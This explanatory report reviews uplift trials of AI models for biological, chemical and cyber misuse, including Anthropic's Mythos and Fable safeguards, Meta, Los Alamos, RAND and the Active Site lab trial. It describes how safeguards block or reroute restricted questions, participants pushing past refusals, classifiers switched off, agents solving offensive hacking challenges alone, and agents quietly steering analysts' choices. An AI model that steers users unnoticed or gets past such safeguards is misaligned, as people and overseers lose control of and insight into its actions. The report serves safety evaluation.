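The Mythos 5 trials took participants' skill with AI into account. For the biological attack scenario, each team had a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an AI "power-user". No team produced a plan without critical gaps. An exercise with a beneficial purpose, on crop disease, paired each biologist with a dedicated AI expert.

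These groups are more like the skilled users safety researchers worry about. But Anthropic described no internet-only teams for either exercise, so neither can measure uplift the way a randomized trial does. The chemical scenario did have a control group of three, and Anthropic reported significant uplift over that group but didn't publish either group's scores.

In the crop disease exercise, three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three specialists' teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". That is possible, but chance is a simpler explanation, since generalists would take both top places one time in five if the six teams finished in random order. Another is that the AI experts may have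 differed in skill. No teams worked unaided, so it is also unknown how large the specialists' advantage would have been without the model.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialists and three generalists, and this time the specialists' teams scored marginally higher. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists'. One strong or weak team could change the order, so the reversal does not show that Mythos 5.1 is worse at replacing specialist knowledge.

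Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. They may be right, but people are poor judges of what they could have done without it. A control group would have tested their belief directly.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two exercises in the November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth elements. In the first exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for submissions from an earlier exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Teams also had significant trouble with particular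 product interfaces and tools, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's abilities.

The estimates of working days are also a misleading way to compare the usefulness of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, because the exercises set different tasks. For the crop disease exercise with Mythos 5, graders put the equivalent effort at 72.5 days on average, almost five times the figure for Mythos 5.2. Both figures are graders' estimates of how long the work would take without AI, and nobody did the work that way.

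Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed its next risk threshold. The 2025 planning trial did set numerical limits in advance, though one was unreachable.

### What experts noticed about users

The experts who tested these models described how users' skill affected the help they got, but their observations were not controlled comparisons. Several who tried Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this impression might arise partly because people have trouble recognizing errors outside their own field. In the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, by contrast, the model gave more help to people who had more expertise and were better at eliciting it.

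Both findings can be true, because beginners may improve more on what they could do alone while experts still end up with the better plan. Beginners may also overestimate the help they get because they cannot see which parts are wrong. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The model tended to present an optimistic plan but readily revise it when someone objected. So a participant who asks "are you sure?" may do better than an equally knowledgeable one who doesn't.

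Much of the Mythos 5.1 assessment depends on a few people's judgments. Three chemistry experts rated the model: two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero for uplift. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. But they thought this conclusion relied too heavily on subjective ratings from a small panel, and called for more experts and new automated tests. They were also concerned that Anthropic had not reported any independent assessment of the biological and chemical risks, although METR had assessed the model's ability to automate AI research.

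The reviewers also had doubts about elicitation in the automated tests. In one RNA design task, the model could use a graphics processor, two hours of tool time and a million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers estimated that the human experts whose scores served as the benchmark had received two to ten times as many resources. If a larger budget would have raised the model's score, the standalone score also underestimates what the model can do.

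### One model under two names

Anthropic has sold its most capable models in Fable and Mythos pairs since June 2026. The two models in a pair have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but Fable is available to the public and has stronger safeguards. By November, organizations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programs for beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

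The name "Mythos 5" is easy to misread in Anthropic's biological attack trial, because participants generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot rather than either of the products on sale, Mythos and Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards than Fable but is not necessarily helpful-only. The Mythos 5.1 card is inconsistent about safeguards, describing the model in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. It also states that all the risk evaluations used the final snapshot, then describes red teaming on an earlier, helpful-only one.

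An outside team can buy access to Fable, but it would need a helpful-only model to repeat Anthropic's own trials, and Anthropic provides that only by arrangement with selected evaluators.

When Fable's additional classifiers detect a restricted topic in the Claude apps, the question goes to the latest model in the weaker Opus line, which was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out, and the app notifies the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a block with a stated reason by default, but they can choose to have an Opus model answer instead. Anthropic also kept its older, narrower filters for harmful chemical and biological requests.

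According to Anthropic, the additional safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. That average covers all users, most of whom don't use Claude for biology, so the share could be much higher in a trial consisting entirely of biological tasks.

### What a trial of Fable would measure

If a trial gave novices Fable 5 through the app for a biology task, Fable would answer their general questions, but Opus 4.8 would answer many of the specialized ones. If most of the points depended on the specialized questions, the participants' scores would largely reflect the older model, even though everyone in the AI group was nominally using Fable 5. Anthropic reported a similar pattern in its benchmarks, where Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 wherever the classifiers intervened.

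This also changes how the safeguards affect uplift. RAND's teams went back to the internet when LLM A refused, which moved their results toward the control group's. A Fable user whose question goes to Opus 4.8 still has a capable assistant. The safeguards may therefore reduce uplift only to roughly what the older model would provide, so Fable users could outperform the control group even if the safeguards restricted Fable as intended.

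How a team accesses a model matters as much as the product name. Two teams could test Fable 5 on the same day, one through the app and the other through software with the default settings. If participants asked a restricted question, those using the app would get an answer from Opus, while those using the software would be blocked.

Safeguards can also affect results outside the areas they target. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The weights were identical, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The same blog describes users complaining in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, when a classifier was actually passing difficult tasks to Opus 4.8. Participants in a trial could make the same mistake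 and give up on a model they had barely used.

Anthropic changed the biology safeguards again in August 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the change, intended to reduce false positives, cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%. According to R&D World, that figure applies only to harmless, elementary biology and medical questions, and Anthropic did not publish the block rate before or after the change. The rate could have fallen from 20% of such questions to 3%, which a student working through basic material would notice, or from 2% to 0.3%, which few people would notice.

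Professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. Trials of Fable 5 in June and September could therefore differ in two ways under the same product name. In September, novices would meet fewer interruptions on elementary questions, and a newer model would answer the restricted ones. If uplift rose between the two trials, the rise would not be due to a change in Fable's weights.

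The research team should therefore report the date or range of dates of any trial of a safeguarded model, and how participants accessed the model. The team should also report how many of each participant's questions were blocked or answered by another model, and which model that was. Some of Anthropic's interfaces record each switch to a different model, so teams using them can count the switches instead of asking participants to remember them.

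## Search, documents and code tools in Meta's and Los Alamos's trials

The trials described so far differed in their tools as well as their safeguards. In OpenAI's January 2024 study, GPT-4 could not search the web or run code, while Anthropic's participants in 2025 had Claude's Research tool. A tool can increase the AI group's advantage by letting the model do more, by reducing the skill the user needs, or by giving the group material that the control group lacks. Extra material can make a result misleading, because the control group might have done just as well with it.

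### What each tool adds

| Tool | What the model gains | Skill the user no longer needs | Material the control group lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Recent and specialized information | Choosing search terms and reading through results | None, if controls have the internet |
| Supplied document library | Specialist texts | Finding and selecting papers | The selection, and any papers controls can't open |
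| Code execution | Exact calculations and tested programs | Programming | Any paid software that comes with it |
| Image and voice input | A view of the user's work | Describing a problem in technical terms | None |
| Agents | The ability to act and correct mistakes | Carrying out steps, and often choosing the next one | Any programs supplied with the agent |

Web search gives the model pages that may not have been in its training data. Control participants can open the same pages, so the tool mainly saves the work of finding and reading them. Products such as Deep Research save more of that work, unless the trial limits their use, as Zhang and colleagues did.

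A retrieval system searches a fixed set of documents for passages related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Someone has to choose those documents, and if the research team does so only for the AI group, the measured uplift includes the benefit of the team's selection.

Language models can make mistakes in long calculations, but they can avoid many of them by running a short program. Participants in the control group can usually install the same free software, but novices would have to learn to program before they could use it this way.

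Beginners can send a model a photograph of something they cannot put into words. This helps only if they think to send one, which many participants in the Active Site trial never did, and if the model can interpret it. Ordinary laboratory images are often ambiguous. Existing tests use images selected for scientific papers and may miss this ambiguity, which is partly why OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026.

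An agent works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. With a chatbot, the user has to carry out the action, for instance by copying a command, running it and pasting the error message back. An agent therefore makes the biggest difference to work done entirely on a computer, while in a wet lab someone still has to handle the samples.

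### Meta's planning exercise

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's tests of Llama 3, a family of models that anyone could download. In one exercise, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. In some teams, neither person had formal training, and in others, both had some training and practical experience in science or operations.

The control teams had only the internet. The AI teams also had Llama 3, which could search the web and read PDF files, run Python code, use the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, and retrieve documents from a library. Meta had built the library in advance, using a keyword search to collect hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

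Experts scored each plan on four stages of an attack, using measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. They then went through a Delphi process, a structured way to compare and revise ratings. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either of the two versions of Llama 3, or for either the chemical or the biological scenarios.

The library makes the null result somewhat more convincing, because the AI teams gained too little for Meta to detect even with a ready-made collection of papers. If they had done better, it would have been impossible to tell how much of the gain came from Llama 3 rather than the library. However, the tools may have hindered the teams, who had only six hours to write a plan while learning to use an unfamiliar system. A keyword search is also likely to collect irrelevant papers along with useful ones.

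Meta also ran a preliminary study with a power analysis, which estimates how many participants a trial needs to detect an effect of a given size, and judged its sample sufficient. But Meta's account omits the number of teams, the effect size it was looking for and the average scores, so it is unclear how small an effect the trial could have detected. A trial designed to detect a doubling of scores could easily miss a 25% increase.

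Meta recruited people at two levels of skill but did not report results separately for each level. It also did not report how much experience participants had with AI, whether they had any training with the tools, or whether Llama 3's safeguards were on.

### Meta's hacking exercise

Meta's cybersecurity trial used a much simpler setup, a chatbot window with Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how 62 Meta employees tried to break into practice systems on a hacking simulation service. Half were experts in offensive security. The other 31, whom Meta called novices, had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour on one challenge with only the internet, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3.

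With Llama 3, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes per phase. Neither group's completion rate changed significantly, and no novice completed every phase of either challenge.

Everyone used the model second, so the results combine its effect with the effects of an hour's practice and any difference in difficulty between the challenges. Practice would make Llama 3 look more helpful than it was, but some second sessions may have overlapped with participants' scheduled meetings, which would make it look less helpful. Meta could have balanced most of these effects by giving half the participants the model first and varying which challenge they used it for.

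The chatbot may have slowed people down. According to Wan and colleagues, some participants may have hesitated to interrupt Llama 3 because they wanted to leave complete answers for the researchers. One published answer took 37 seconds to generate. At that speed, thirty answers would take almost 19 minutes of a one-hour session, although people could read while they waited. One experienced participant complained that the model often reduced efficiency "by trying to be more helpful than it needed to be".

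The published results are for Llama 3 without Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard. Wan and colleagues used helpful-only models in a separate phishing test, but did not say whether the model in the hacking trial was also helpful-only.

Agentic tools might not have helped the participants much in 2024. In other tests, Meta let Llama 3 write and run its own commands against a practice system, and every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. But Meta had not tried advanced prompting methods, and Wan and colleagues acknowledged that users with deep security knowledge, retrieval or better agent software might get further. Anyone who downloaded Llama 3 could add such tools, so Meta's simple setup did not show the most that users could do with the model.

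### Ten novices at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet. The other five could also use ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model, and were encouraged to use its "deep research" mode. Over three days in the lab, participants tried to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common laboratory procedure. Anyone who failed could try again.

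| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. If the model had no effect and the same four people would have finished on their first attempt in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. On the other two measures, the groups differed by only one person.

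An expert offered help to anyone in either group who got stuck. For ChatGPT users, this could include help writing another prompt, so the expert supplied some of the AI proficiency that a novice working alone would lack. Experts also gave participants brief guidance before a second attempt. This help may partly explain why the control group did well enough for the researchers to conclude that the task was poor at revealing uplift.

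In preliminary work for the pilot, the researchers tried video and voice, expecting untrained people to respond better to spoken and visual instructions. Volunteers, who had received only general instructions on using the system, found the interface distracting and mostly relied on text. Some disliked the voice or the frequent questions, and some had trouble positioning the camera. The researchers later settled on typed prompts.

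The model also repeatedly generated instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, notes that such confidently stated mistakes can waste hours in a laboratory and make unsafe improvisation more likely. Novices would also struggle to recognize the mistake because they might think they just hadn't found the button.

Switching to o1 and typed prompts seemed to solve these problems, though it is unclear which change was responsible because both happened at once. But people then complained that o1's answers were too detailed and slowed them down, much as the experienced participant at Meta had complained about Llama 3. A practiced user would ask for a shorter answer. Awkward interfaces and long answers can therefore reduce a beginner's realized uplift much more than the available uplift.

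The Los Alamos researchers still expect video and voice to be essential for an AI laboratory assistant.

### From chatbots to agents

Cybersecurity tasks are well suited to agents because a model can carry out almost every step itself. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly assigned half of the 157 participants to use AI. Those participants used models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots.

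Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks that made up a complete attack on a practice system. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains with or without AI, and the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

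Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, but did not help equally with every later task. Half of the AI group had requests refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could get from safeguarded chatbots.

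RAND then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only minimally, when a process stopped responding.

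This is strong evidence that models had become able to do the work, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from agentic tools, because the models were also newer. To separate the two effects, RAND would have needed to run a 2025 model as an agent or give participants a 2026 model as a chatbot.

No novices took part in the second study either. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That is plausible given how little the researchers contributed, but they acknowledged that some non-technical people would find installing and running it daunting. A beginner might also not know what to do when a process hangs. In at least one run, a model built on another model's earlier progress on the same system, which saved time and money.

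The challenges also had no active defenders, so solving them is easier than attacking a well-run company. Agents have since improved further. AISI, which commissioned the first RAND trial, found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks).

### What users contribute when they have an agent

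A hacking competition at the university William & Mary provides a closer comparison of people and agents. It lasted 24 hours and had 17 new challenges. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 competitors. They gave the 41 a two-minute training video and a chat assistant with tools, a library of hacking knowledge and a choice of three Claude models. The study had no control group.

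The team also gave the challenges to four kinds of agent software running the same three models. The best combination, a proprietary agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points in about four hours and would have come second. The same agent with Opus 4.1 would have come fifth. RAND's participants had used Opus 4.1 as a chatbot with little success on the harder challenges, so part of the improvement in RAND's second study probably came from agentic tools. However, the challenges were different, and the agents at William & Mary had up to three attempts at each.

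Tools did not make up for a weak model. The best agent's score fell to 1,100 with Haiku 3.5, the least capable of the three models. With the stronger models, agents that could install and use any program did much better than agents restricted to a fixed set.

Before the competition, 80% of the participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. During it, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with a short request to solve it. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically returned the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Many were running commands and returning the results by hand, which agent software does automatically and probably faster.

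Tang and colleagues identified poor prompting as the main obstacle. People with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. Novices' conversations contained 91% of the problems with guardrails. But the team measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people had solved with AI. That measure partly reflects security skill, so the gap in success can't be credited entirely to AI proficiency.

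A better comparison is among people who knew little about hacking. Of those with AI experience, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those without it completed no more than one challenge. Each group probably had only about a dozen people, and those who had used AI on security challenges may have learned some hacking by doing so.

In NeuroGrid, a much larger competition run by the training company Hack The Box, agents seemed to help skilled people most. According to MSSP Alert, a trade publication, teams with agents worked 1.4 times as fast overall and 4.1 times as fast when they included highly skilled people. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. Hack The Box concluded that the benefits depend on how well people direct the agents and check their work.

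Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* suggests that NeuroGrid may have produced the largest controlled dataset of its kind, but it was not a randomized trial. The analysis compared 120 teams that registered to use agents with 958 that registered as human-only. Skilled teams with well-prepared agents may have been especially keen to register them, which would exaggerate the benefit of agents for experts.

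NeuroGrid's results suggest the opposite of RAND's tentative finding that novices gained more from chatbots. Both could be right, since the same agent might narrow the gap between experts and novices on easy challenges and widen it on hard ones. If an agent can finish a task alone, the user's skill hardly matters. If it gets stuck, an expert can notice and redirect it, but a novice often cannot.

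None of these studies randomly assigned novices to use either an agent or the internet alone. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed only one person, a skilled IT professional who was new to hacking competitions and used an agent. It compared this person's results with those of people who had competed without an agent.

Randomized trials have tested agents on legitimate work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), Microsoft tested its own product, an agent that helps security analysts check suspicious emails. Analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Part of the efficiency gain came from how the agent ordered the emails, which analysts could benefit from without writing any prompts.

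Working with an agent can also make it hard for people to tell which decisions were theirs. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 experienced data analysts a coding agent. For each of several decisions, they randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favor. On the analytical decisions, participants followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent. Researchers who want to know what users contributed in an uplift trial should therefore check the agent's logs as well as ask the users.

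## The Active Site laboratory trial and its four-hour AI training

The Los Alamos pilot, with ten novices, was too small to show whether AI models help beginners do physical laboratory work. The Active Site trial, held in the summer of 2025, had about 150 participants. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

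### What each group had

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. Between June 26 and August 22, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The five tasks modeled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. After a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, participants had to keep cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus, and measure an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.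 They could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which arm each sample came from.

The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm, and the two arms worked in separate rooms or areas. Active Site blocked AI tools for the control arm, including the AI summaries above search results. Four control participants later reported using AI once or occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. People in both arms could read online forums but could not post questions, or email or message anyone for help.

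The AI arm could use the same websites and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start, the models included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. Active Site added GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, so GPT-5 was available for the last 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 for only the last five. By the time GPT-5 arrived, half of the AI arm had already succeeded at cell culture. The results therefore mostly reflect the models available at the start of the summer.

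OpenAI's models accounted for about 42% of the tokens, Gemini for 33% and Claude for 26%. Since participants chose their own models and could switch at any time, the trial cannot show which model helped most. Novices also had to work out which model to trust with which question.

The models in the Active Site trial had their safety classifiers turned off. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the setup a little differently, saying that "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Both descriptions could be accurate if only some of the models had such safeguards to begin with.

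### Four hours of training before the lottery

All participants took a four-hour, vendor-neutral introduction to language models. It consisted of self-paced interactive exercises on features such as image analysis and document reading, and on ways to guard against invented answers. The exercises used generic scenarios, some close to biology but none from the study. Participants also got written guidance on prompting.

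Active Site held the course before assigning participants to arms. Training both arms after assignment would also have kept the course's benefit from counting as uplift, but control participants would have known they were learning to use AI that they could not use for the next eight weeks. Some might have stopped paying attention or quit. Holding the course first gave everyone the same reason to take it seriously, and meant that dropouts during the course could not unbalance the arms.

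The paper's methods section defines the AI arm's treatment as "access to LLMs with LLM training and the internet". A reader who sees only that sentence would wrongly think that the control arm had no training.

One possible drawback is that people who have just learned to use AI may be disappointed to end up without it. If they then try less hard, AI will look more useful than it is. The surveys show little sign of this, since the two arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout the study.

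Every participant took the course, so its effect on their AI proficiency can't be measured. Someone in the AI arm who attended every session spent 39 times as long in the laboratory with the models as in the course, and so probably learned to use AI mostly through practice. In a survey in the fifth session, participants in both arms rated language models as fairly easy to use, with an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. This rating doesn't measure whether they could get good laboratory advice from the models.

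### The results

Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) completed the core sequence, the trial's main measure. Success rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and from Hong and colleagues, who also calculated the ratios. A ratio above 1 favors the AI arm.

| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Ratio (95% interval) |
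|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. The core result is especially sensitive to small changes. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, that arm's rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other arm's.

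Cell culture came closest to a clear effect (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the control arm, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Randomization protects this comparison less, because access to AI could have influenced who kept coming, although 64 people from each arm did. The p-values are also one-sided, so they test only for a benefit from AI, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. The AI arm did succeed about six days sooner on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.02).

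People in the AI arm also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Active Site tracked, all except the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a modest lead at the start can carry through the rest.

The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues built after seeing how few people had succeeded. The model combined the results from all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's ability, and predicted the effect on a similar task that was not in the trial. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, is 0.74 to 2.62. So if 20% of people could do such a task with the internet alone, about 28%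 could do it with AI, with a plausible range of roughly 15% to 52%.

For the core sequence, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the AI arm had done slightly worse, because the model also used results from the tasks where the AI arm did better. Combining results this way is reasonable if AI helps about equally with different kinds of laboratory work. If AI helps with growing cells but not with assembling DNA, an average across the two could be misleading, since a person must succeed at both.

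Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a much larger effect. They assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence. Parry and colleagues asked superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), biosecurity experts and virologists to predict these rates, and the median forecasts were 12% for the control arm and 27% for the AI arm. The virologists' forecasts of 30% and 40% were the furthest off, but they implied a smaller relative gain than the superforecasters' 8% and 16%.

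So few participants succeeded that the trial could have missed even a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, by the paper's calculation. The trial is therefore better evidence against the large gains that forecasters expected than against a near doubling of a low success rate.

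### How people used the models

Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a session. They spent more time with language models than with any single website, and ran fewer internet searches than the control arm. But their total use over the eight weeks varied widely, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person.

The finding that 40% never uploaded an image may be too high, because it counts only uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models. The data from Claude did not include uploaded files, so anyone who sent photographs only to Claude would count as never having sent one. Even so, many people apparently ignored a feature that the course had covered.

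When Active Site asked which resources had helped, participants in both arms named YouTube more often than anything else, including any individual model in the AI arm. This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because answers naming AI were split among several models while YouTube counted as one resource. Still, a video of someone handling cells may well teach a beginner things that are hard to put into words.

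Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped. The AI arm's loss of confidence suggests that its participants were not gradually learning how to get good answers. But they may also have moved on to harder tasks or become better at noticing mistakes.

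### Better prompting or better models?

Heavier users of the models were not detectably more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign that participants may have lacked prompting skill. People who uploaded more images were not detectably more successful either (odds ratio 0.95, 95% interval 0.59 to 1.52).

The same data would appear if the models could provide little more help, even to an expert prompter. Someone may send a hundred messages without making progress because they don't know what to ask or because the model can't provide the answer, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

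Prior experience with AI is a more direct test. If participants lacked prompting skill, those who had used AI more before the trial should have gained more from access to it. The data suggest they gained less. Access to AI multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8 overall, and each additional standard deviation of AI experience multiplied that effect by 0.57. By a rough calculation, AI tripled the odds for people one standard deviation below average in experience (1.8 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 3.2) and gave almost no benefit to people one standard deviation above average (1.8 × 0.57 ≈ 1.0).

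This pattern could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The 95% interval for the multiplier runs from 0.28 to 1.16, which mostly excludes the large extra benefit for experienced users that the prompting explanation would predict.

This result calls for caution because participants rated their own experience, which is only a rough guide to proficiency, and because the course may have brought inexperienced participants closer to the rest. Active Site also collected its baseline surveys in the fifth session. If those surveys included the question about earlier AI use, participants answered it after learning which arm they were in, and those in the AI arm had already used the models for several days.

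Cell culture may also have been the wrong task for finding an effect of prompting skill. More than half the control arm succeeded at it, so the AI arm's success rate could have been at most 1.8 times as high. Hong and colleagues chose it because too few people succeeded at the later tasks for this kind of analysis. One of those tasks, cloning, may have been a better test of prompting skill because it depended on long genetic sequences that a person could give the model well or badly. But only 12 people in the AI arm succeeded at cloning, far too few to divide by skill.

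The chat logs from the cloning task support the view that the models themselves were a problem, since they show the models often producing incorrect sequences and recommending the wrong materials. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control arm did, but they were not noticeably more likely to request the correct ones.

Even some of these errors may be partly due to how users asked, since a better prompt might have prevented them. Rodriguez and colleagues later reanalyzed the transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

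The best evidence that the models could have helped participants more comes from outside the trial. METR notes that o3, one of the models available from the first day, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A model that can do this could presumably help a student whose cells are dying. But experts wrote those questions, and a beginner asking for help might leave out the relevant detail because it didn't seem important. That omission would reflect a lack of biology knowledge as much as a lack of AI proficiency, and a longer course on prompting might not fix it.

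Some of the missing help may also have been hard to deliver in text. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this trial and the one by Zhang and colleagues, interprets the YouTube ratings as a sign that people still learn hands-on skills better through demonstration. That may be right, but the trial's results do not fit it neatly. The clearest signs of a benefit from AI were in cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. AI users did no better at cloning, even though it included a good deal of work that people could do on a screen.

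The cloning evidence favors the explanation that the models were not good enough, at least for that task. For the other tasks, either or both explanations could be true. Hong and colleagues say that benchmarks may overestimate how much AI helps untrained novices, and that their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. Righetti likewise describes the result as the combined effect of what the models could do and what participants could get out of them.

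### Would fluent, determined people have done better?

Some critics blame the low use of images more on the training than on the models. They argue that a general prompting course is too abstract, and that participants should have seen specific uses, such as sending a model a photograph of their cells and asking whether the cells look healthy. The course did cover image tools, so a complete lack of instruction can't explain the 40% figure. But an exercise with an unrelated picture may not prompt someone to photograph a dish of cells three weeks later.

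Lessons built around the study's tasks would also have taught some biology. Giving them to both arms would have kept the comparison fair, but participants would have started the trial slightly less inexperienced. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies train participants more intensively and more often. More image uploads might not have raised the success rate, since participants who sent more images did no better. Righetti also thinks more data is needed to know whether images help.

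Critics also doubt that an hourly wage, which participants earned, attracts anyone as determined as a person who wants to cause mass harm. They suggest a substantial bonus for completing the tasks. Active Site did pay a bonus "upon completion of the protocol", but it is unclear from this wording whether participants had to succeed at the tasks or only stay until the end of the study. If the bonus was for attendance, it worked well, since participants came to 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but it gave them no extra reason to repeat a failed experiment.

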